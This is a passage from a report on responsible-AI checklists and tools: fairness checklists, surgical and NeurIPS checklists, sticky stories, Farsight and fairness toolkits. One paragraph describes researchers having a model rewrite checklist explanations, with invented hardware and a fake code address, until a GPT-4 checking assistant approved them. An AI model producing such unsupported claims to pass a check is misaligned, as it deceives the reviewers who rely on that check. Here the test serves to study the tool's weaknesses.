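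The largest new job was turning the checklist items into tasks. One item has teams consider who will gain or lose power because of the system. The policy specialist loved the question but expected colleagues to respond, "Well, what do I do about that?" Someone has to answer them, assign the work, set a date and decide how urgent it is compared with other work. The researchers call this "articulation work", the planning, coordinating and persuading that allows other work to happen. They found that colleagues and employers undervalued it.

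A single checklist item can take a lot of this work. Testing a prototype against fairness criteria is much the same task as the one in the 2022 workshops, where the two planning sessions alone would have taken a team of four 12 person-hours. Agreeing on a measure was especially slow. Madaio and colleagues describe a fraud-detection team whose client's fraud specialists wanted the strictest possible model, while the client's business side didn't want almost every customer flagged. One participant said the dispute "came close to becoming a literal fight", and the team eventually gave in to the business side. A team may have to settle a disagreement like this to complete the short item "Define fairness criteria".

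Adapting the checklist also had benefits. The manager who used DrivenData's list said the opening discussion reduced the need for explanations later. If someone asked why a model's data included race or gender, the team could point to its earlier decision that it needed them to measure unequal effects. A consultant thought people who had been through the exercise a few times would start to notice problems without the list.

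A general-purpose checklist therefore saves its writers effort but leaves much of the remaining work to each team that uses it. If ten teams at the bank each spend a day adapting the same list, much of that work is probably identical. A central specialist could choose the error measure, find the age data and write the test once for every lending team, but the teams would then miss the discussion through which participants expected to learn. Madaio and colleagues suggest that designers leave some "positive ambiguity" in such resources so that teams have to interpret them, which is reasonable advice for a team that can spare half a day. For a team that can't, it seems better to do the shared technical work centrally and leave the team only the questions about its own product, though neither study tested this arrangement.

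### Evidence of use in products

In 2020, the researchers planned to evaluate the checklist through pilot studies with teams. The 2024 study used interviews instead and does not report how any of the three previous users' systems changed. Microsoft's project page, *AI Fairness Checklist*, describes the aim of helping teams adopt the list but does not name any product that has used it. Companies may have used it without publishing anything about it.

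Deng and colleagues cite the 2024 study as evidence of a "notable shift" from earlier years, when fairness checklists were rarely part of daily work. That claim is too strong for a study with three previous users, recruited partly through message boards about AI fairness. Both checklist studies examined what practitioners thought of the checklist and how they adapted it or expected to adapt it. Neither compared releases made with and without the checklist, so they can't show whether it changed a decision or prevented harm.

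The pressures that participants described in 2020 have persisted. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), based on interviews with 26 practitioners, reports that fairness often got lower priority than delivery deadlines, model performance and product features. Eleven of the 26 described using ordinary performance measures as a proxy for fairness. At the bank, relying on those measures would hide the new model's errors on older applicants.

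### Permission to speak or cover for the company

Participants in the 2020 study saw a checklist as a way to make objections less personal. An engineer who might otherwise look like a troublemaker for raising a concern can point to an agreed item and show that they are following a procedure. Several participants compared this to the "big red button" of software security, which lets someone halt a release. One said that with accessibility checks, which test whether people with disabilities can use a product, it no longer mattered whether one person or many asked for a review. Even so, teams at that company kept releasing products with accessibility problems for some time before they began to hold such products back.

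The same checklist can protect a company that has changed nothing, because the completed form is evidence that someone considered the risks. The policy specialist in the 2024 study thought it could reassure reviewers who joined a project halfway through that the team had already shown "some level of due diligence". This is useful when the team has done the work, but a reviewer who sees only the form may be just as reassured by answers rushed out before the meeting.

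Academic publishing offers some evidence of how people fill in such forms. Researchers who submit papers to major language technology conferences answer 23 questions about ethics, risks and methods. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) analysed the answers for 3,214 papers accepted by one such conference, EMNLP 2025. Authors who answer "no" to a question that applies to them are supposed to explain why. In the main part of the conference, about 45% of 2,074 such explanations were blank or no more than ten words long. About one in six authors who answered "no" to whether they had discussed the risks of their work left the explanation blank. Some who answered "yes" referred readers to a section that covered only technical shortcomings rather than risks.

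Word counts are a crude measure of effort, since length doesn't determine whether an answer is honest or empty. The authors were also describing papers, which are very different from products with customers. Still, many wrote almost nothing, even though they apparently knew that the conference would publish their answers. Jinnath and Zhao recommend a minimum word count, but an author in a hurry could easily meet it by padding.

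The fairness checklist sets tasks instead of asking yes-or-no questions, but it too depends on written explanations, so its effect depends heavily on who reads them and what that person can do. Participants in the 2024 study were often unsure who should judge whether an item was complete, or who could stop a release after a bad result. A product manager wanted an adviser with the training and authority to approve each step. The manager who used DrivenData's list worried that a compliance officer would turn the exercise into "busywork", and preferred to give data scientists something they could use to start a conversation with decision-makers. That manager also thought the checklist worked only for people who engaged with it in good faith, and had no method for persuading a company to do so.

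A checklist could plausibly give engineers permission to speak up. A junior engineer at the bank could raise the error rate for older applicants at the go/no-go meeting by pointing to an item on the list, which is less risky than raising it unprompted. In the release decision itself, the checklist seems more likely to provide cover, because the product manager could write that pension records were missing, promise a fix in the next version and release the model anyway. The engineer would be in a stronger position if someone outside the team had to approve that explanation before release, but neither checklist study tested such a rule.

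## Checklists in surgery and at the NeurIPS conference

The studies of the fairness checklist did not measure whether it changed any product, but researchers have measured the effects of two other checklists that people complete under time pressure. Surgical teams use one in the operating room, and researchers fill in the other when they submit a paper to NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), a leading machine-learning conference. The surgical evidence is stronger because it includes data on deaths and complications, although surgery is very different from building AI.

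### The three pauses in the surgical checklist

The World Health Organization (WHO) launched its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, list its 19 items, which the team goes through aloud at three points in an operation:

- At "sign in", before the anaesthetic, at least a nurse and an anaesthesia professional confirm the patient's identity, consent and allergies, and prepare for breathing problems or heavy bleeding.
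- At "time out", before the first cut, everyone gives their name and role. The team confirms the patient, site and procedure, the surgeon describes the critical steps, and someone checks that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour.
- At "sign out", before the patient leaves the room, a nurse goes through the counts of needles, sponges and instruments and the labels on specimens, and the team discusses the patient's recovery.

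Each pause comes while the team can still act on what it finds. A missing sponge is much easier to retrieve before the patient leaves the room than a week later. Most items also have a factual answer that someone present can give in seconds, which is rarely true of questions about fairness.

### Eight hospitals, then a whole province

Haynes and colleagues tested the checklist between October 2007 and September 2008 in eight hospitals, including ones in Seattle, London, New Delhi and rural Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals adopted it and 3,955 afterwards. All the patients were 16 or older and having operations other than heart surgery. Each hospital had a local project leader, support from its management and a full-time data collector. The researchers told the local leaders where their hospital's practices fell short, and helped train staff with a video, a conference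 call and a visit.

The results were striking enough that Britain's National Health Service began a nationwide programme within weeks of publication. Ontario's health ministry announced that, from July 2010, hospitals would have to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) used health records to compare two three-month periods at each of 101 hospitals. One period ended three months before the hospital adopted its checklist, and the other began three months after.

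| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| **Sample** | 3,733 patients before, 3,955 after | 109,341 operations before, 106,370 after |
| **Deaths** | 1.5% before, 0.8% after (p = 0.003) | 0.71% before, 0.65% after (odds ratio 0.91, 95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03) |
| **Complications** | 11.0% before, 7.0% after (p < 0.001) | 3.86% before, 3.82% after (odds ratio 0.97, 95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.03) |
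| **Introduction** | Local leader, training and feedback | Public reporting, with no compulsory team training |
| **Evidence of use** | Staff took all of six key safety steps for 34.2% of patients before and 56.7% after | Hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010 |

The p-value of 0.003 means chance alone would produce a difference in deaths at least this large about three times in a thousand. In Ontario, the odds ratio of 0.91 means the odds of death were 9% lower after adoption. The confidence interval, from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase, is the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

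The Ontario figures are therefore consistent with a modest benefit, since distinguishing a 9% reduction from chance would have required roughly twice as many operations. But they are hard to reconcile with the near-halving of deaths in the eight hospitals. A drop that large would have lowered Ontario's rate to about 0.38%. No single Ontario hospital's death rate changed significantly, while complications fell significantly at six and rose significantly at three.

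### Why the two results differ

One explanation is that Ontario's hospitals introduced the checklist without consistently using it. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* reports on an editorial by Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health, who doubted that hospitals were using the checklist as often as they said. The eight-hospital study gives his doubt some support, because even with trained data collectors and committed managers, staff took all six key steps for only 56.7% of patients. However, 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals had run an educational programme or something similar when they introduced the checklist, so most had made some effort.

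Urbach and colleagues also cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became compulsory. Compared with before its introduction, the odds of death were 77% lower when staff fully completed the checklist and 57% higher when they did not complete it. Staff are probably most likely to skip a checklist when a patient is in immediate danger, so much of the difference may reflect how ill the patients were rather than a benefit from completing the checklist.

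Three months was probably long enough to detect a change, since Urbach and colleagues got similar results with longer and shorter periods. A lack of practice can't easily explain why Ontario did worse either. The Ontario teams had three months to get used to the checklist before the second period began, whereas Haynes and colleagues started counting in the first week of use and still found a large effect.

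The first study may also have overestimated the checklist's benefit. Neither study had a comparison group of hospitals without the checklist. Staff at the eight hospitals also knew they were in a study, and people often work more carefully when they think someone is watching (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found that the improvement did not depend on whether an observer was in the room, but this does not rule out an effect from knowing about the study.

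At one lower-income hospital, the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 29.8% to 96.2%, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The checklist prompted staff there to give a treatment already supported by good evidence. At one high-income hospital, however, staff took all six steps for about 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better communication within the team might explain that drop, but so might something unrelated to the checklist.

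Ontario's hospitals were more like the four high-income hospitals in the original study. Deaths at those four hospitals fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, but each period had fewer than 20 deaths, so chance could explain the difference (p = 0.18). The checklist probably helps most where teams often omit something important, and the average improvement in the original study was probably larger than a well-equipped hospital should expect.

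In a response published by Longwoods, clinicians who had helped introduce the checklist across Canada objected to the methodology of the Ontario study and feared that its publication would harm patients.

### Later studies and emergency operations

Later research has not settled the disagreement. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a 2016 review of 25 studies, found that checklists did not consistently reduce adverse events after surgery. One of those studies, of 45,591 patients in 28 European countries, found no clear relationship between checklist use and death rates within individual countries. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a 2024 review, covered 13 studies, none of them a randomised trial.

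Some studies with longer follow-up have had better results. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* cites a five-year Australian study in which deaths fell by 23.3% after hospitals introduced the checklist, and an Italian study that found 27% fewer deaths within 90 days of surgery but no difference within 30 days. A checklist has more time to take effect in a longer study, but other things also have more time to change, and surgery tends to become safer over the years anyway.

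Emergency surgery provides the evidence closest to the situation of an engineer with a release due. *Impact of surgical checklist and its completion on complications and mortality* notes that some healthcare workers object to using the checklist in urgent operations because it might cause delays. *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, a 2026 audit of a neurosurgical centre in Nepal, found that staff had not filled in the checklist for 38% of emergency operations. They held the "time out" in 67% of emergencies and marked the surgical site in only 20%.

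*Surgical checklists* cites a study of emergency surgery in which deaths fell by 62% and complications by 36% after hospitals introduced the checklist. If that result is even partly right, staff are skipping the checklist in operations where it could do a lot of good.

### The NeurIPS checklist and code sharing

NeurIPS authors work to a deadline more like an engineer's. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre et al., 2020) describes a programme the conference began in 2019 to make published experiments easier to repeat. The conference encouraged authors to share their code and invited volunteers to try to reproduce the results of accepted papers. Authors also had to complete a checklist when they submitted a paper and again when they sent in the final version. Its items included how they had run their experiments and whether they had reported error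 bars, which show the uncertainty in a result.

The share of accepted NeurIPS papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019. NeurIPS introduced its code policy and its compulsory checklist for new submissions together, so the rise cannot be attributed to the checklist alone. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, introduced a code policy in 2019 but did not adopt the checklist until 2020, and 67% of its accepted papers in 2019 had code. This suggests that much of the increase at NeurIPS came from the policy or from a general trend towards sharing code.

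The authors' answers were not fully reliable. About 40% said they had included code with their first submission, but reviewers confirmed this for only 71.5% of those papers, though some reviewers may have missed the code. In a survey, reviewers reported 5,298 cases in which authors had provided code and said they had looked at it in 2,255 of them. Only 34% found the checklist answers useful for evaluating a paper.

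Pineau and colleagues acknowledge that they had no conclusive evidence of an effect on paper quality. They did not measure the accuracy of answers to most questions, or whether authors benefited from answering.

### An AI assistant that checked the answers

By 2024, the NeurIPS checklist had 15 questions. Several concerned safety and ethics, including one about whether authors had put safeguards in place before releasing models with a high risk of misuse. Authors answered "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and explained each answer.

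Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024), in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, offered authors an assistant that used OpenAI's GPT-4 to check these answers before submission. For each question, the model received the paper, the author's answer and the explanation. It returned comments and a rating of "no concerns" or "needs improvement". Only the authors saw the results.

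The researchers announced the assistant eight days before the deadline for abstracts. They received 539 registrations and 234 submissions, which covered 184 different papers. All participants were volunteers, and only 63 completed the survey afterwards. About 70% of them found the assistant useful, though they had been more enthusiastic before they used it. A similar share planned to change their paper or their answers.

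Most of the planned changes were small. Of the 35 survey responses that described a change, 14 mentioned better explanations on the checklist, and six mentioned more detail about experiments, data or computing. Two authors intended to correct a wrong answer. Authors submitted 40 papers a second time and rewrote at least one explanation in 39 of them. More than half of the rewritten explanations were at least twice as long as before, but the added length does not show that the research had improved.

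The assistant rated every submission "needs improvement" on between eight and 13 of the 15 questions, and more than half of the submissions received 12 or more of these ratings. An author with a few days left could hardly tell from them which problems mattered.

Of the 52 survey responses that described problems, 20 mentioned inaccurate feedback and 14 said the assistant was too strict. The feedback often included requests for information that the authors believed was already in the paper. One request was for details of the set-up of a thought experiment, which the assistant had mistaken for a real one. In another case, the assistant took a discussion of interpretability to mean that the research had involved human subjects. Five authors thought the advice was useful but had no space left to follow it. GPT-4 is much weaker than the models available in late 2026, so a newer assistant would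 probably make fewer of these mistakes.

Goldberg and colleagues tried to fool the assistant by having a second model rewrite the authors' explanations over three rounds, using the assistant's feedback and leaving the papers unchanged. Scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. The assistant accepted some new explanations that described hardware not mentioned in the paper or gave a made-up address for the code. A better model might not solve this problem. Anyone who uses such a tool to approve work, and not just to advise the person doing it, has to check the explanations against other evidence.

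### What NeurIPS requires in 2026

The checklist is still compulsory. In 2019, authors could leave the comment box empty, but NeurIPS (2026) now asks in its paper template for one or two sentences of explanation for every answer, even "not applicable". It rejects papers that lack a checklist without reviewing them, and publishes the final answers with each accepted paper. Publication may encourage care, but it did not stop many authors at the EMNLP conference from leaving their explanations blank.

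Authors may answer "no" if they give a good reason, and NeurIPS encourages but doesn't require them to share code. This makes honest answers less risky, since authors who expected a "no" to get their paper rejected would have a strong reason to write "yes".

The rules are less clear about whether reviewers have to use the answers. NeurIPS tells authors in the template that reviewers "will be asked to use" the checklist as one factor in their evaluation, but in its main-track handbook, NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers only to "feel free to use" it. A reviewer with several papers to finish could reasonably decide not to use it.

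NeurIPS's *ai reviewing experiment* describes a 2026 test in which some reviewers use an AI system with minimal guidance and others use one with more structured guidance. The senior reviewers who judge the reviews will not know which group each review came from. This design is better than a before-and-after comparison, but the test concerns how people write reviews, so it will not show whether the authors' checklist improves papers.

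### What a product team can borrow

The surgical pause is easy to copy because it is tied to an event that happens in every operation. The bank's team could stop for five minutes before cleaning the data, before releasing the model and a week after release. At the first pause, someone would ask whether the team still has the age column it needs for testing. At the second, someone would read out the error rates for younger and older applicants. With four people present, the three pauses would take one person-hour per cycle. Comparing the error rates takes longer, so the team would have to do that before the second pause.

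Assigning a particular person to read the answers matters as much as the timing. In the operating room, particular people have to speak while the others are there to hear them, whereas at NeurIPS every author must write answers that no particular reviewer has to use. The bank could name one person, other than the engineer who changed the model, to read out the figures and compare them with the limit the team had set. That person would need to see the test results, since a written assurance can be as empty as the explanations that fooled the AI assistant.

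The case for a short list is weaker, because none of these studies compared a short checklist with a long one. It rests mostly on the time available. A surgical team can get through 19 factual items in three brief pauses, but a product team can't settle 19 open questions about fairness that quickly. The bank might do better with two or three items per pause, each with an answer someone can look up.

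The mortality figures from surgery do not transfer to AI products. Surgeons already knew that antibiotics given at the right time prevent infections, so a reminder could save lives. For many risks in AI products, teams have no remedy that is nearly as well tested. Hospitals can also count deaths within 30 days, while the bank may never learn which of the customers it refused would have repaid their loans. Even hospitals in Ontario did not reproduce the original effect.

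The Ontario results are also a reason not to judge a checklist by how often people complete it. Hospitals there reported near-perfect use, but their complication rate stayed almost the same. The bank would learn more by counting how often a pause led the team to fix or delay a release, and by checking a sample of the answers against the test results.

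## Tools that prompt ML engineers to look for harm

Checklists and pauses work only if people are willing to take part. In 2023, one technology company had templates, step-by-step workflows, training and a governance team that coached engineers through responsible-AI work. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe data scientists there who mostly ignored this support.

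Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in an earlier version of the same paper, explain how they gathered this evidence. Between April and November 2023, they sat in on three governance meetings, eight project meetings and four sessions in which a member of the governance team worked with a data scientist. They also interviewed or talked informally with a few staff. In total, they observed for about 22 hours and took more than 50 pages of notes.

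One data scientist who was filling in a system design template skipped the sections on fairness and validation and traced only the data sources she needed for her current task. A developer said she would use the assessment templates only if the company made her. Another team completed them after finishing the work, solely to show clients that it had complied. Responsible AI came up once, in passing, in the project meetings that the governance team joined, and the teams treated it as a low risk compared with client deadlines.

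Asking people directly didn't help much. When asked about possible concerns, one data scientist immediately told the researchers, "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project". The researchers suspect that staff had learned from news coverage to think of unfairness as a matter of race and gender, so a project that involved neither seemed safe.

The researchers studied a single company. They saw meetings, not daily coding, and weren't allowed to make recordings. However, they watched people skip the guidance, whereas most studies in this field rely on what practitioners say about themselves. They had planned to help the company strengthen its templates, checklists and audits, but concluded that better templates would not solve the problem.

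### Champions and non-champions

Nahar and colleagues divide practitioners into champions, who promote responsible-AI work by choice or because it is their job, and non-champions, who don't promote it. They argue that most practitioners are non-champions, but that researchers have mainly studied champions, who are more likely to volunteer for a study of AI ethics. A tool that works well in such a study may not help data scientists who would skip a section on fairness.

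The same doubt applies to the studies of the fairness checklist. Participants feared that their colleagues would just tick the boxes, which is what people at this company did.

### How the system writes a story

As a remedy, the researchers showed engineers short stories about harm caused by the engineers' own product. In one, a company uses AI to schedule lift repairs. The system learns that hardly anyone uses the accessible lift and delays its maintenance, until the one employee who depends on it is trapped for hours during a shareholder meeting. An engineer who works on maintenance software might never have considered that it could have a fairness problem.

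The researchers call these "sticky stories", after *Made to Stick*, a book about why people remember some ideas and forget others. Each story should be concrete, severe, surprising and relevant to the engineer's work, and the set should be diverse. The stories are meant to make engineers question the belief that their project carries no risk, since people seldom re-examine unchallenged beliefs.

The system that writes the stories uses OpenAI's GPT-4o. It begins with the engineer's description of the product, its purpose and a typical use, and then works through eight steps:

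1. It takes a fixed list of harms, such as unequal access to opportunities.
2. It lists people the product could affect, including unexpected ones. For a film recommender, these might include producers as well as viewers.
3. It gives these people characteristics such as age, gender and ethnicity.
4. It writes a first story for each combination of harm and person.
5. It writes new stories, using the first ones as examples of what to avoid, because a model's first attempts tend to be predictable.
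6. It sorts the stories into ten groups by similarity and draws from the five smallest groups, where the unusual ones are.
7. One model makes the stories more concrete and severe while a second checks the result, for up to three rounds.
8. It picks the two most severe stories.

For the bank, the result might be a story about a retired bus driver who can't get a loan to adapt his bathroom because the model treats his pension as no income. An engineer who deleted the age column while tidying the data might then see why the column mattered.

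The researchers compared 120 of these sticky stories with 120 ordinary ones of about the same length, which GPT-4o wrote from a single instruction. GPT-4o also did most of the judging, after the researchers checked that its ratings largely matched a person's. It rated 78% of the sticky stories as surprising and all of them as concrete, compared with 35% and 2% of the ordinary ones. But it rated only 89% of the sticky stories as relevant, compared with 98% of the ordinary ones, because some were so dramatic that they were hard to connect with the product. This is a weakness because the tool is meant for people who already think the subject has nothing to do with them.

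### The experiment with 29 practitioners

To reach people who were not already champions of responsible AI, Nahar and colleagues advertised their study as one about evaluating machine-learning models in general, rather than about ethics. They received 291 responses and excluded those that looked careless or fraudulent or came from people with a strong interest in responsible AI. Each of the 29 participants in the final analysis received a $35 gift card.

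Participants worked on their own projects, using a tool modelled on Microsoft's impact assessment template. In each of two tasks, they listed possible harms, and ways to reduce them, under one fairness goal. Everyone did the first task without stories. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned participants to see either two sticky stories or two ordinary ones.

| Average per participant | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
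|---|---|---|
| **Time on first task, without stories** | 7.5 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| **Time on second task, with stories** | 8.3 minutes | 16.6 minutes |
| **Harms named in first task** | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| **Harms named in second task** | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| **New categories of harm in second task** | 0.31 | 1.38 |

On the second task, people who saw sticky stories spent twice as long as those who saw ordinary ones, a difference much too large to be due to chance. This comparison between the groups is the most reliable. Comparing the first task with the second is less reliable because the stories always came with the second task, when participants had had some practice and might have been tired. The sticky-story group was also quicker on the first task, which makes the tripling of its time look more impressive than the difference between the groups.

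Participants thought aloud as they worked, so the researchers could hear how they used the time. Of the 17 who expressed surprise or enthusiasm, 15 had seen sticky stories. Some participants in the other group skimmed, and one asked whether they could copy and paste a story as the answer. Thinking aloud in front of a researcher probably made everyone more thorough than they would be in their normal work.

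The researchers classed 24 of the 29 participants as non-champions. Nine of them knew little about responsible AI and were keen to learn, seven followed their employer's rules, six called the subject important but did little about it, and two dismissed it. One of those two, who worked on code generation, spent two minutes on the first task without naming any harm. After calling the first stories implausible, this participant conceded that a model could work worse for code written by people who don't use English. Both dismissive participants saw sticky stories, so nobody knows how they would have reacted to ordinary ones.

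The five champions named harms about equally well with either kind of story. That fits the researchers' suspicion that earlier tools suited people who needed little persuading, but five people are too few to confirm it.

### The cost of longer reflection

Nahar and colleagues treat time spent as a sign of engagement, but an engineer with a release due has little time to spare. The sticky-story group took about four minutes per harm named in the first task and about seven in the second. The stories got people to work longer and think more widely, but did not help them name harms faster.

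At 17 minutes per fairness goal, an engineer at the bank would need about 50 minutes to cover three goals, compared with 16 minutes at the speed of the first task. That is little time at the start of a project, but if a team released a new version every working day and repeated the exercise each time, each person would spend almost 17 hours on it over four weeks.

The researchers counted the harms and sorted them into categories but did not assess how likely each was, so a longer list is not necessarily a better one. Stories chosen for their severity could lead a team to spend its only spare day on a dramatic but unlikely failure instead of examining the 20% error rate for older applicants.

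The study also did not measure whether listing harms and suggesting remedies led any team to delay a launch, change a model or run another test. Two months later, the researchers sent all 29 participants a survey. Nine replied, six of whom had seen sticky stories. Those six described changes such as recruiting more varied people for data collection and checking labels more strictly. The three from the other group reported mostly plans. The answers are encouraging, but people who had made changes were probably more likely to reply, and nobody checked what they said.

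### An extension that prompts for missing documentation

One of the earlier, less dramatic tools dealt with model cards, short documents that describe what a model is for, how well it works for different groups and what ethical risks it carries. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2022) first examined 132 sets of documentation from companies, the code-sharing site GitHub and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Only 35% discussed bias or ethics, and fewer than 10% described how the developers had dealt with an ethical problem or gave any measurements.

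Hugging Face had adopted the term "model card" on its pages and published training material on how to write one. Only one of the 50 Hugging Face documents in the sample discussed ethics or bias, so these measures evidently weren't enough to get most writers to address them.

Bhat and colleagues then built DocML, an extension for JupyterLab, the notebook program that Harrison and colleagues also used for their fairness alerts. DocML keeps a panel with the sections of a model card open beside the code. A short explanation appears when the user points at a section title, and links lead to good examples. If any section is empty when the user exports the card, DocML displays a suggestion to fill it in, but the user can export the card anyway.

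The researchers tested DocML with 16 people in sessions of about an hour. Half had the extension, and all had been told about model cards beforehand. Each person received a notebook with a poor model card, then spent about 20 minutes choosing and documenting a model and another 20 building a new one. Three of the eight people with DocML added something about ethics, such as the model's use of race as an input, compared with none of the eight without it.

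This is weak evidence because if three of the 16 participants were going to write about ethics anyway, all three would land in the same group by chance about one time in five. One of the three also couldn't use DocML until the end of the second task because of a technical fault. The extension didn't make people more accurate either. The researchers had planted three errors in each model card, and the group with DocML corrected nine of a possible 24, while the other group corrected ten.

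Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory is a poor place to test a nudge, because telling participants about model cards already reminds them. They had wanted to watch developers use the tool over a long period, but too few developers wrote model cards to make that practical.

### Farsight and the moment of writing a prompt

DocML appears while someone is building a model. But many people now build AI products by writing a prompt for an existing model instead of training one, and some of them are designers, writers or lawyers. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for these people that works inside the program where they write the prompt.

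Farsight first displays a small warning symbol beside the prompt. Someone in a hurry can stop there, but clicking the symbol opens a sidebar with news articles about AI failures, chosen for their similarity to the prompt, and an LLM-written list of possible uses and harms. Another click opens a diagram in which the user can explore and edit uses, affected people and harms.

Before building the tool, the researchers talked to ten Google employees who wrote prompts. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI usually thought about harm while writing a prompt, but none of the other six did. When all ten rated how helpful the design ideas were, the warning symbol averaged 3.3 and AI-generated examples of use averaged 4.1. They seem to have wanted help with thinking more than a signal that something might be wrong.

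The main study had 42 participants, also from Google, and measured how well people could list harms once they no longer had the tool. Each participant had up to ten minutes to list the harms that an email summariser might cause. They then spent up to 25 minutes on a second product with one of three aids: Farsight, a lighter version of it, or a written guide that combined Microsoft's harm-modelling exercise with a list of 20 kinds of harm. Finally, they had another ten minutes to list harms from an article summariser without any aid.

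People who had used Farsight named 2.42 more harms in the last task than in the first, and those who had used the lighter version named 3.00 more. Those who had used the written guide named 0.14 fewer. The guide covered similar material, so the difference in format probably explains much of the gap, although Farsight also supplied examples specific to the product. Both tasks had the same time limit, so the gains didn't come from extra time on the last one.

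Wang and colleagues also had seven people with experience of responsible AI rate how likely and how severe the harms were. The average ratings did not change, which suggests that the additional harms were about as serious as the others. But the raters hardly agreed. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement, they scored 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. If experienced reviewers can't agree on which harms matter, a product team with a longer list still has most of its work to do. Farsight did not help users prevent the harms it found.

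### Fairness toolkits and the risk of false confidence

Engineers use fairness toolkits later in the work, once they have a model to test. These free code libraries calculate differences between groups and offer methods for reducing them. Two of the best known are Fairlearn, which Microsoft started, and IBM's AI Fairness 360, which had more than 71 measures of bias by 2022. With such a toolkit, an engineer at the bank could do the group comparison in a few lines of code.

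Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, watched 11 practitioners use two fairness toolkits for the first time. The participants had to predict which pupils at Portuguese secondary schools needed extra tutoring. Most copied code straight from the toolkits' examples, and only one tried to reason about which measure or characteristics suited the problem.

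The toolkits changed what some participants chose to predict. Of the seven who began by predicting a number, such as a pupil's mark, five switched to sorting pupils into categories because the toolkits supported that better. A bank that did the same might check whether its model approves and refuses loans fairly but overlook the interest rates it offers.

Seven participants also took the shortcut of removing or ignoring sensitive information such as sex. They had already encountered fairness problems at work, so people familiar with the subject make this mistake too.

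Time pressure explains some of this behaviour. In a survey accompanying the sessions, 14 of the 24 people who answered the question said they would look for the fastest solution to a fairness problem. Deng and colleagues conclude that a toolkit has to be quick enough for people to use but not so easy that they use it carelessly. They suggest adding warnings about common mistakes, like the warnings static analysis tools give about faulty code.

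Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, interviewed 30 practitioners while they worked through a task on hospital readmissions. Twenty had used a fairness toolkit before. The other ten did the task without one, received a tutorial, then did a similar task with the toolkit available. These ten did not think about fairness on their own before the tutorial, but afterwards they began to discuss unfair results and ways to reduce them, though sometimes superficially.

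But many trusted the toolkit too much. Six of the ten newcomers ran every measure it offered without considering what each one meant, as did four of the nine people with moderate experience and two of the 11 with a lot. One participant said that "fairness for many companies is just a small checkbox". At the bank, a team that used the toolkit this way might find that the model approves the same share of older and younger applicants and report that it is fair, although it makes five times as many errors about the older ones.

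The falling numbers suggest that experience protects people, but the kind of experience seems to matter too. Everyone who had discussed fairness with researchers or with colleagues from other disciplines chose measures to suit the case, whereas half of those who had learned about the measures mainly through code ran them all. One newcomer said the interviewer's questions had changed their view more than the toolkit had. This supports having reviewers who ask questions, but it is also a reason to be cautious about the improvement after the tutorial, since an interviewer asked every participant to explain their choices.

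Balayn and colleagues found no sign that the toolkits made people think more or less about harms outside the model's results, such as whether a hospital should use the model at all. Stories and Farsight address more of these harms because they start from the people a product might affect.

### Who the tools reached, and for how long

| Tool and study | How participants came to the study | Non-champions | Later follow-up |
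|---|---|---|---|
| **Sticky stories**, Nahar and colleagues | Advertisements about evaluating models, with screening for low interest in responsible AI | 24 of 29 | Survey after two months, nine replies |
| **DocML**, Bhat and colleagues | Social media and personal contacts | Unknown | None |
| **Farsight**, Wang and colleagues | Mailing lists and contacts at Google | Probably some, but motivation not measured | Final task in the same session |
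| **Toolkits**, Deng and colleagues in 2022 | Personal contacts who had met fairness problems at work | Probably few | None |
| **Toolkits**, Balayn and colleagues | Contacts, social media and the toolkits' own channels | Ten of 30 new to fairness, though volunteers typically wanted to learn | None |

Only the sticky-story study set out to recruit people who didn't already champion responsible AI. Farsight's participants rated their experience of responsible AI at 2.55 out of 5 on average, so many were not experts, but they may still have cared about it. Even the sticky-story participants had agreed to spend an hour with a researcher. The data scientist who skipped the template's fairness section would have had to open that section before the tool could show her a story.

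Nahar and colleagues doubt that nudges such as DocML's change people's attitudes for long, and hope that stories will. Their two-month survey is too small to settle the question. But an engineer may not need a lasting change of attitude if a prompt appears every time the work reaches the same point. The bank could use stories once, before anyone chooses or deletes data, and then show a short display of error rates by age in every later cycle.

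Using such stories repeatedly would probably weaken their effect. The researchers expect practitioners to grow numb to extreme examples, and a team that read about two new disasters every fortnight might soon skim them as quickly as the comparison group skimmed the ordinary stories.

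## Automated warnings during code review at Facebook and Google

Automated code warnings can be much shorter than stories, and engineers may see them on every change they propose. Large software companies have used such warnings for years and counted how often engineers act on them. Most of this evidence comes from ordinary software engineering, so the warnings concern crashes and security holes more than harm from AI.

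### One program with two fix rates

Infer is a static analysis program that Facebook uses on its mobile apps and some of its server code. It follows values through many files, so it can find faults that a reviewer reading a few changed lines would miss. One common fault is using a value that may be empty, which can crash an app.

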